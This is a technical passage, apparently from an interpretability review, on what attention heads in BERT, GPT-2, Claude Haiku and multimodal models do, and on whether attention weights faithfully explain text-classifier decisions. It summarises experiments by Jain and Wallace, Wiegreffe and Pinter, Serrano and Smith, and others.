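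In a follow-up, *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study how much data heads need before they specialise. They trained small BERT models from scratch on datasets of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared quite suddenly within a certain range of dataset sizes. In the mathematical model, the change is a true phase transition, and weaker features need more data than stronger ones. If the same holds for classifiers, a head might learn to serve a category with clear clues from far less data than any head would need for a category with subtle clues.

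Catteau and colleagues also found that heads can differ without having learned different features. When there is too little data and only a weak penalty on large weights, heads differ because they have fitted chance patterns in the training sample. So if two heads in a classifier seem to favour different categories, the difference should be checked on texts not used in training.

### Same map, different categories

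Two heads can attend to the same token and serve different categories. Suppose the earlier layers of a news classifier have gathered information about a football club and its finances in the final full stop's vector. Two heads in the last layer each give that full stop 90% of their attention, but one head's value matrix extracts the information about football and the other's extracts the information about finances. Their attention maps would look alike, but single-head performance would link the first head to sport and the second to business.

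Something like this may be common in BERT's last layer, where Halevi and colleagues found that nearly all heads attend to the same sentence separators but produce different outputs. Heads can also attend to different words but support the same category. For example, one head might attend to "striker" and another to "league", and both might add to the score for sport.

Koresh and colleagues ran into the same limitation with images. When a head recognised an image's category, a picture made from the head's attention output sometimes closely resembled the image, while the other heads' pictures didn't. This happened for only a small fraction of the images they examined, so they concluded that such pictures can't be used to measure how the heads divide the work.

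A researcher describing a head in a classifier therefore needs to establish separately which words it attends to in each category of text and which categories its output helps to recognise. If a head attends to sport words and also helps to recognise sport, the first may explain the second. The researcher could test this by replacing the sport words and checking whether the head's score for sport falls.

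### One attention vector per category

A classifier can be designed to produce a separate attention map for each category. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes one such classifier, CAML, which assigns hospital discharge summaries the codes used to record diagnoses and procedures. There are 8,922 codes, and an average summary has about 1,500 tokens and 16 codes.

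1. A convolutional layer, which slides a window of ten words over the text, produces a vector hₙ for each position n.
2. Each code c has its own learned vector u_c, which works like a fixed query. The attention weight of position n for that code is exp(u_c·hₙ) / Σₖ exp(u_c·hₖ).
3. The model adds up the vectors hₙ, each multiplied by its weight, to get a summary of the text for that code.
4. A separate output for each code turns this summary into a probability. The codes don't compete, so a text can receive many of them.

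Each code needs only 101 extra parameters, because all the codes use the same vectors hₙ. The model computes about 13 million attention weights for an average summary. Each code has its own attention map by construction, so the category a map belongs to is already known. The maps for two codes can still give weight to the same passage, and those for related diagnoses often should.

CAML was also more accurate than a similar network that used max pooling instead of attention. On average, 71% of CAML's eight highest-scoring codes were correct, compared with 58% for the other network.

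To test the maps, Mullenbach and colleagues drew 100 predicted codes at random. For each code, they showed a physician four short passages, each extracted by a different method, without naming the methods. CAML's passage was the one with the highest attention weight. The physician selected the passages that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
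|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

CAML did better than the network without attention, but not clearly better than word overlap, which uses no trained classifier. With 100 codes and one physician, a difference of two is not meaningful. Word overlap had an advantage, though, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases in which the text and the description had no words in common, about 12% of the test data. CAML can still select a passage in those cases.

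Some of CAML's failures were obvious. For a code for systolic heart failure, it selected a passage about the heart's mitral valve, which the physician didn't select. Logistic regression selected a passage that mentioned systolic dysfunction, which the physician rated highly informative.

The test also only measures whether a passage would convince a physician. Word overlap scored well even though it is unrelated to CAML's decisions, so a good rating can't show that CAML relied on the passage.

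Later researchers replaced the single physician with larger sets of marked evidence. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) used MDACE, clinical records in which professional coders marked the evidence for each code. Current explainable coding systems largely picked out the same evidence as the coders. The marked evidence also matched the codes' descriptions to some extent, which helps explain why simple word overlap did well in the earlier test.

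Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, point out that MDACE often marks only one piece of evidence for a code, so a system can lose points for finding another valid one. They had medical professionals mark 150 discharge summaries more fully, with about 36 passages per summary instead of 14. One of the classifiers they studied, PLM-ICD, puts an attention vector for each code on top of a transformer. Its attention maps are harder to interpret than CAML's because a transformer's vector at each position can contain information from much further away than the ten words CAML's covers.

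Passages chosen by a language model, Gemini 2 Flash, agreed well with the professionals' choices. Li and colleagues therefore added a training penalty when a code's attention weights didn't match such passages. This can make the maps more convincing, but they then partly reflect Gemini's choice of evidence, not just what the classifier learned to attend to from the codes.

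## Is there one feature behind a head's behaviour, or several?

Some heads do several unrelated jobs, while others seem to do one job that looks different from topic to topic. In GPT-2 small, about 90% of heads appear to do more than one job, although that figure depends on what counts as a separate job. Several heads can also share a job.

A head in a news classifier might help to recognise both sport and business because it responds to numbers, which are common in match reports and company results. Or it might respond to team names in sport stories and to currency symbols in business stories. Counting the categories the head helps to recognise can't distinguish these explanations. Testing it on a weather report full of temperatures would help, because only a head that responds to numbers should respond to the report.

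This test requires a precise guess about what the head detects. Without such a guess, researchers can compare the vectors inside the head, or the features that make up those vectors.

### A head for years, long words and line breaks

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was already known to help measure the length of a line of text. They found that the head did three things across a broad range of texts.

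- **Line breaks:** it attends from a line break to the previous one. This is the known behaviour, which works out the width of the line with help from heads in the layer before.
- **Years:** the model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words:** the model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

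The three might still be a single behaviour, because tokens that look different to a reader can have similar vectors inside the head. Luger and colleagues checked this possibility.

1. They collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest.
2. For each pair, they recorded the query, the key and the vector that the head passed on.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the vectors along those directions.
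4. They coloured the points using rules based only on the tokens. A pair counted as a year, for example, if the attended token was "1" and the next token was a three-digit number.

The three colours formed separate clusters in all three plots, so the head handles the three kinds of pair differently at every stage. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat the plots as a source of hypotheses. Vectors can differ along a direction that has no effect on the attention score, and behaviours can be separate along directions that the plots leave out. A stricter test, which nobody has yet run on this head, would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and show that together they reproduce the original head's output.

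Even the year behaviour doesn't fully follow a simple rule. When Luger and colleagues broke down individual attention scores, the main contribution came from a feature for "1" paired with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tested the years one at a time in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The rule holds for 987 of the 1,000 years, but the 13 exceptions are recent years that are probably common in modern text. Neither the attention maps nor the breakdown of the scores had revealed this limit.

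An attention head can do several jobs without mixing up the results, because its output can vary along many directions. It can put information about years along one direction and information about line breaks along another, and later layers can read each separately. A single neuron in a feed-forward network writes along only one direction, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two.

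### A head that picks out relevant content

Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for its role in answering multiple-choice questions. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the model which year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A small group of heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct option and copied its letter. Their attention scores came largely from a "correct answer" feature on that option. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature there and added it to a wrong option, the model's answer changed.

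When Luger and colleagues ran one of these heads on a broad range of texts, none of the examples where it attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The type of plot that had separated the three jobs of the year-and-line-break head showed one continuous cloud for this head. Breaking down the attention scores was more informative. In a quiz, a sentiment-labelling task and a dialogue between two speakers, the head matched a feature meaning roughly "about to produce content of this kind" with a feature marking earlier content as relevant. It then copied the information stored there.

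The individual features were completely different in the three cases. For instance, the quiz feature on the query side never occurs with the sentiment feature on the key side. So the head might have one general behaviour, or many specific ones that follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix, W_K, and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. Before the multiplication, these features were nearly at right angles to each other. The same analysis of a year feature in the year-and-line-break head found only other features about years.

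An invented example shows how a matrix can merge such features. The vector (1, 0, 0.2) stands for "correct quiz answer" and (0, 1, 0.2) for "the label that applies". The third number represents a property they share, such as relevance. The vectors' cosine similarity is only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. If W_K keeps only the third number, both vectors become 0.2 and the head can't distinguish them.

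But a matrix can also merge features that share nothing. If W_K adds up the numbers in a vector, it maps both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to 1. The result for the answer-selection head therefore shows only that the head treats the features alike, not that they have a property in common. The evidence for a common property is that a person reading the list can see one.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they aren't convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description of "relevant content" isn't precise enough to predict where the head will attend in a new text. Almost anything a model is about to repeat could count as relevant, so it is hard to imagine an example that would disprove the description.

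It's also uncertain how far the original explanation applies to other models. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests Llama 3 models with the question before the options and after them. In the second format, an option's tokens can't encode whether it answers the question correctly, because the question comes after them. The post examines only heads with a direct effect on the answer. According to the post, a circuit based on "correct answer" features could still work indirectly or use the same heads.

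Kamath and colleagues found a clearer case of one function across different subjects. They asked the model whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether a banana is red. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended more strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, while others, called discordance heads, did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, although the features involved were about numbers. Describing the heads as responding to whether two things fit together is more precise than saying they attend to "relevant content", since it predicts how attention will change when one word changes. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because they don't know what other kinds of match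 the heads can detect.

### Reading text, or naming what is in a picture?

Heads that seem to specialise in reading text in images also have a broader use. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) studied four models that take both images and text. They placed random English words on photographs, asked the models to transcribe them, and scored each head by how strongly its output favoured the right word. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages left the models unable to do the task. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from the late layers did less damage.

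In one of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, what the two highest-scoring heads attended to depended on the prompt. Given a cartoon with a subtitle, they attended to the subtitle when the model was prompted for a transcription, to a mouse when it was asked which animal was in the picture, and to a lifesaver when it was asked about the lifesaver's colour. "Text-reading head" is a reasonable label on the preceding evidence, but it doesn't cover all of this behaviour.

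Feucht and colleagues then forced the top 10% of heads in a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to attend to parts of the image without text. When the heads attended to a bird's wing, the model produced the word "feathers", and when they attended to a branch, it produced "branch". These results all fit the single description that the heads turn whatever part of the image they attend to into a word. Written text is one case of this, and the one where the output is easiest to check.

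The attention maps come from two heads and one picture, and the forced-attention test used many heads at once, so neither shows that every head in the group has the general role. A broader test combined the value and output matrices of the top heads, applied them to the vectors of image tokens, and used the resulting words to locate objects in photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, average precision was 0.41, against 0.30 for random heads. But decoding the image vectors without any heads gave 0.37, which suggests that much of the information was easy to read before these heads processed it.

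### Concepts that look clean on one dataset

The names of the answer-selection head and the text-reading heads are based on narrow sets of prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes the same problem for neurons. A common way to interpret a neuron is to look for a shared theme among the sentences that activate it most. When Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with four datasets, the top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to have a clear theme in each, but the theme differed between datasets. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 different themes across the four.

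Directions chosen at random in BERT's vector space looked about as meaningful as the neurons. One reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Another is that any one dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A direction that doesn't correspond to a single concept can therefore still produce a convincing list of examples.

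Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which hold across datasets, from concepts that hold within one dataset. They studied neurons and directions, but the distinction is also useful for heads, especially in classifiers, because most classifiers are trained and tested on one kind of text. In a collection of one-line film reviews, for example, the year-and-line-break head would seem to have only two roles. That description would be good enough to explain decisions about those reviews but wrong as a general account of the head.

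A rule can hold almost perfectly on sentences written to fit it and still explain only part of a head's behaviour. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, one head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's vectors also fitted the pattern. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to those of other cities (+0.01). Yet many of the real texts in which the head was most active had no odd one out, and some weren't about places at all. The rule is probably a real part of what the head does, but the 98% figure doesn't measure how much of the head's behaviour it explains.

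### Splitting heads into features

Going through heads one by one is slow, and the results depend on which examples a person happens to look at. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a more systematic method. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, before W_O mixes them. In GPT-2 small, this is a vector z of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions dᵢ, each of length 1, and describes every output as

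z ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is never negative and usually zero, and b is a constant vector. In most layers, 15 to 21 features were active at a time on average.

The first 64 numbers of each direction belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. This makes it possible to calculate how much of a feature comes from each head:

share of head k in feature i = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

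where dᵢₖ is head k's part of the direction and ‖dᵢₖ‖ is its length. If a feature's direction has a part of length 0.8 in one head, a part of length 0.6 in another and nothing in the rest, the shares are 57% and 43%. To see what a head does, you list the features in which it has the largest share and look at texts that activate them.

Kissane and colleagues examined 30 random features from each layer of GPT-2 small and judged about 80% of them to be interpretable. For example, one feature is active inside questions, and another is active when the text has just mentioned a number and the next number in the sequence is likely to follow.

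They then inspected the top ten features of each of the 144 heads. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, so these heads may have a single role. The other roughly 90% seem to do at least two different things.

Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoder. The top features of head 2 in layer 10 involved both repeating digits and completing web addresses, so they wrote prompts for each task and switched off the layer's heads one at a time. On both tasks, the model's error increased most when they switched off head 2, so this head contributes to both.

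The 90% figure is still rough. A single misread feature was enough to disqualify a head, but allowing one or two exceptions adds only eight heads to the 14 that passed, so misreadings can't explain most of the result. Deciding when features are related is a bigger problem. All ten features of head 10 in layer 5 track the general context of a text. The survey counted this head as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated, but "keeps track of context" would also fairly describe a single role. The figure could also be too low, because ten features are few and a head that passed might have other roles among its lower-ranked features.

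The autoencoder can also divide a single behaviour into many features, because each feature is limited to one direction. When a phrase recurs in a text, induction heads attend to the token that followed it the first time, which helps the model predict that token again. A person would call this one behaviour, but Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features for it, such as one for when the next token is "board". Luger and colleagues see this splitting as a general weakness of such methods. Counting features can therefore make a head look much more polysemantic than it is.

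Looking at the features can still reveal differences between heads that share a label. Heads 1 and 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small are both induction heads, and they seemed redundant. Head 1's top features were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text, while one matching token was usually enough for head 5. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this by changing real texts so that only one token still matched. Head 1's average attention to the token that induction would pick fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5's remained at 0.43.

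The autoencoder can't explain why a head attends where it does, because it works only from the output. These results also don't show how many roles a head has in a fine-tuned classifier. GPT-2 small has to predict all kinds of text, whereas a classifier only has to choose between a few labels and may not use all the roles its heads learned in pretraining.

### Features spread over several heads

One feature can also depend on several heads, and then the attention map of any single head shows only part of the mechanism. This might help explain why Kovaleva and colleagues could disable heads with a recognisable linguistic role in BERT without reducing accuracy.

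In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such features by replacing a layer's attention with a multi-token transcoder, which they trained to imitate the original layer with 100,000 features. Each feature reads one direction from a token's vector, moves the result to other tokens, and writes one direction there. Each feature also has its own weighted mixture of all the heads' attention maps, which determines where the result moves. One feature tracks negative sentiment that is about to be reversed, and its output changes sign after the reversal.

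Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which every feature had to use the map of a single head. To reach the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They count this as moderate evidence that real features are spread over heads, but ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings presented at a lab meeting. A mixture of maps is also more flexible than a single map, so it could fit the layer better even if no feature in the model were shared between heads.

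Some features may also extend over more than one layer. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same overall error. But a joint autoencoder can also need fewer features when both layers carry the same information, such as the topic of the text, even if their heads don't work together.

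In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of a small generative model, Pythia-160M, with about 6,000 narrower ones. Each writes along only one direction, and only 64 are active for any token. About a quarter of the narrow heads corresponded to several original heads. For example, one that predicts that "you" will recur was split almost equally between two original heads in the same layer.

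Luger and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the transcoders, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of a feature spread over heads in a real language model. To count, a behaviour must make little sense in any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together. The "you" example doesn't qualify, because both original heads are recognisable induction heads on their own. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as spread. Heads that share work are easy to find, but it is much less certain that some features can't be found by studying heads individually.

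The most direct evidence that heads share work comes from splitting up a model's weights instead of its outputs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer generative model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the pieces so that only a few should matter for any given input, and the model should still work when the others are removed, even in the most damaging combination found by an automatic search. No piece of the second layer's query and key matrices was confined to a single head.

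One head in that layer looks like a typical previous-token head because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Removing a single piece of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in this head and in every other head in the layer that had attended to them. Removing any other piece had no noticeable effect on that attention. So the behaviour is shared across the layer, although one head shows it most clearly.

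The same head also attends further back, to earlier boundaries in the text. It does this because the piece of the query matrix responsible for attention to recent tokens also combines with a piece of the key matrix that responds to punctuation, line breaks and words such as "and". Nearly every head in the layer seems to take part in this too.

Heads in a layer that share a behaviour may together copy more information than one head could. Each head can read only a small part of another token's vector, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads that attend to the previous token mostly read different parts. They consider this weak evidence because the overlap between the parts was close to what they would expect by chance.

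## Do attention weights show which words decided the classification?

Attention weights show only roughly which words decided the classification. Removing the words with the most attention usually changes a classifier's output more than removing random words, but other methods often find words that matter more. An attention weight also can't show whether a word counted for or against the chosen category. Most of the evidence comes from recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, which should be the easiest kind to explain using attention weights.

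Attention weights are faithful if they reflect what determined the classifier's output. A faithful explanation doesn't have to look sensible. If a classifier calls a review negative because it contains the word "film", faithful attention weights highlight "film".

### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of how important each word is, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both claims mainly on a BiLSTM, a bidirectional recurrent network, with one attention layer on top. Seven of their tasks were binary classification tasks.

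For the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by two other measures. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in a word's input would change the output. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. At 0.4, 70% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The table gives the average τ for each of the two categories.

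| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Drug side effects in tweets | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.29, 0.44 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| World or business news | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.78, 0.76 |
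| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.77, 0.77 |

In the recurrent classifiers, attention weights agreed only weakly with the gradient and leave-one-out measures of word importance. Those two measures agreed better with each other than with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately. Its figures are high partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients. In the simpler model, this makes a word's gradient its attention weight multiplied by other factors, so ranking words by gradient or by attention is bound to give similar results. Leave-one-out, which reruns the whole model without the word, also agreed more with attention in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average. The recurrent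 layer therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement between attention and the other measures.

### Why weak agreement proves little

Weak agreement with other measures is evidence against attention only if those measures are right, and Jain and Wallace didn't treat them as ground truth. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether the other measures agree with each other. They compared attention with five explanation methods, including LIME, which hides words at random, and several gradient-based methods. They used a BiLSTM and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights of all layers into one score per word.

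These are the results for whole film reviews, leaving out two pairs of methods that share most of their calculations.

| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| The other methods with each other | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.07 to 0.14 |

In the BiLSTM, the other methods largely agree with one another, but attention agrees poorly with them. LIME agrees well with the gradient methods although it works quite differently, so the agreement isn't due only to similarity between the methods. In DistilBERT, all the methods agree poorly, though attention agrees slightly better than the rest. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.11, compared with 0.70 in the BiLSTM.

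Kendall's τ also gives a lot of weight to words that hardly matter. Suppose two methods agree on the two most important words in a 20-word review but rank the other 18 in unrelated orders. Only 37 of the 190 word pairs include at least one of the top two words, so τ would be about 0.19 on average, even though a reader would see the same two words highlighted. In a similar example from Neely and colleagues, the heat maps for one sentence classified by DistilBERT look alike and nearly all highlight "technically", but the average τ is 0.01.

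Their third objection is that there may be no single correct ranking. In a review with two equally damning phrases, either could reasonably come first. They recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge attention. Their BiLSTM finding still supports a narrower version of the original result, which is that attention in simple recurrent classifiers ranks words differently from several methods that largely agree with each other.

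### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the trained classifier's word vectors and output layer but changed the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had received most of the attention.

Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.01. For many texts, they found weights with almost no overlap with the originals. One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier's own weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

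For confident predictions, the limit of 0.01 still permits a wide range of other attention weights. If the original probability is 0.01, anything from 0 to 0.02 is allowed, so the score behind it can become much more negative without breaking the limit.

Texts that the classifier identified as records of diabetes patients were an exception. Changing the attention weights for these texts often changed the prediction a great deal, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, provide most of the evidence.

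Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this experiment. They argued that the trained model would never produce the alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace searched for them separately for each text instead of computing them from the model's parameters. They also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

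Alternatives are also easy to find because the model combines many weights into a single score. An average review in the film dataset has 179 tokens, and a vast number of combinations of its 179 weights give the same score. Even in "not a good film", putting 7% of the attention on "not" and 93% on "film" would give nearly the same sum as the original weights. So the experiment shows that the prediction doesn't determine the attention map, but not that the model's actual map misrepresents which vectors it used.

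### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of BiLSTM on six of the classification tasks. They first checked whether the tasks need attention at all by training a version of the model that gave every word the same weight and comparing F1 scores.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 |
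| Anaemia | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Whole film reviews | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| Baseball or hockey | 94.2 | 93.4 |
| World or business news | 96.4 | 96.0 |

On the last three tasks, learned attention hardly helps. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that such tasks can't show whether attention explains predictions. They dropped the two news tasks and kept the review sentences as a borderline case. But the test shows only that a classifier can do nearly as well without learned attention, and a classifier that has learned to use it may still depend on it.

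Next, they trained eight more classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which shows how much attention maps vary when no one is trying to change them. The maps were quite stable on the review sentences. They varied much more on hospital records without diabetes, so finding very different alternative weights for those records is less surprising.

The third test uses the BiLSTM's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. The simpler model combines the results using these weights, which stay fixed, and learns everything else from scratch. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help the simpler model too.

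| Weights used | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| From the BiLSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| From a BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

In the simpler model, the BiLSTM's weights work better than equal weights or the model's own weights on all four tasks, although the differences on review sentences are small. The BiLSTM's weights therefore aren't arbitrary, but a word can be useful to the simpler model without having decided the BiLSTM's prediction. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they could carry information about its prediction, for example by favouring positive words in a review that the BiLSTM classifies as positive.

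The last row comes from the fourth test, which answers the objection that no real model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the training objective was

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on attending differently. They measured the resulting difference between attention maps on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap).

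On whole film reviews, the second model's attention map differed from the original's by 0.62, and its F1 score of 90.5 was as good as the original's. On diabetes, the difference reached 0.41 with no loss of accuracy, but at 0.65 the F1 score fell from 77.5 to 69.0. A classifier can therefore work just as well with a very different attention map, but how different the map can be depends on the task.

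This partly confirms Jain and Wallace's claim, despite the title of the reply. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that it should make people cautious about looking for the one true explanation in an attention map. But the second model has different parameters, and its map could accurately explain its own decisions. Its attention weights also worked poorly as guides for the simpler model on three of the four tasks. They worked well on anaemia, perhaps because they were closer to the original weights there than on the other tasks.

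A model can rely on a word while giving it little attention, as *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) demonstrates.

### Removing the most attended words

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim than Jain and Wallace did. They examined only whether the weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter, ignoring how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Without the rescaling, the summary of the text would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

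They trained 24 classifiers to predict the topic of a Yahoo question or the rating in a film, Amazon or Yelp review. Half were hierarchical networks like Yang and colleagues', in which the final attention layer weights sentences. The other half weighted all the words of the text directly. In each half, some classifiers had a recurrent layer below the final attention layer, some had a layer that combined each vector with its close neighbours, and some had neither.

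In the hierarchical recurrent classifiers, removing the sentence with the most attention changed the category in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing a random sentence changed it in 2% to 5%. The most attended sentence was therefore more likely than a random one to be necessary for the classification, but in most texts neither was. As Serrano and Smith point out, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic. Removing a sentence that contributed to the decision may therefore leave the category unchanged.

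They therefore also removed items one after another, starting with the most attended, until the predicted category changed. If attention ranks importance well, other rankings should rarely change the category with fewer removals. But a ranking by gradient often did. The gradient measures how much the probability of the predicted category would rise if an item received slightly more attention. In 10 of the 16 classifiers with a recurrent or neighbouring-word layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

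Sun and Lu's classifier, whose score s for a text is the sum of the items' scores sⱼ weighted by attention αⱼ, shows why. Removing item j and rescaling the other weights changes s by

αⱼ (s − sⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

The effect of removing an item depends on its attention weight and on how far its score is from the text's. Removing an item with a lot of attention has no effect if the two scores are equal, and such an item can even push the text's score away from the chosen category. In "not a good film", removing "good" lowers the score from −0.29 to −2.44, which strengthens the negative classification. Removing "not" instead raises the score from −0.29 to +0.81, which changes the classification to positive. Removing words in order of attention starts with "good", while removing them in order of gradient starts with "not".

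In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the single item with the most attention changed more decisions than removing the single item with the largest gradient. The gradient's advantage must therefore come mostly from texts in which several items have to be removed to change the decision.

In many texts, a surprisingly large number of items had to be removed before the category changed. For some of the recurrent classifiers, the typical text kept its category until nearly all its items were removed, even though there were five or ten possible categories. Even if the items are ranked perfectly, an explanation that has to include hundreds of words isn't much use to a reader.

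The layer below the attention made a big difference. As items were removed, classifiers in which this layer covered only neighbouring words changed category much sooner than recurrent ones, and classifiers with no such layer, which weighted words directly, changed sooner still. Without the layer, attention also ranked items about as well as the gradient, or better. A recurrent network seems to spread the evidence across many positions, so removing a few leaves copies elsewhere. This may also be why shuffling the attention weights had so little effect in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

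### Did the word count for or against?

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a word is evidence for or against a category. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the word with the largest weight opposed the model's prediction. They removed that word and counted a violation if the model became more confident in its original prediction. They averaged the results of three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention to zero and replacing it with a blank token.

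The text classifiers in the study were recurrent or convolutional networks with one attention layer. The study also included models that answer questions about images, two of which were transformers. The table compares raw attention with three methods that also use the gradient, which here measures how the prediction responds to a change in the attention weight.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
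|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

So in about three in ten texts, the most attended word counted against the chosen category. If removing a word were equally likely to raise or lower confidence, this would happen in half of the texts, so attention does better than that. But it is a poor basis for telling someone why their review got a particular rating.

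Liu and colleagues stress that attention weights lack a sign. The last two rows suggest that the wrong words also get the most attention. Adding only the sign corrects the direction but keeps the same top word. Adding only the size of the gradient can change the top word, but still counts every word as support. On news topics, adding the size helped much more than adding the sign.

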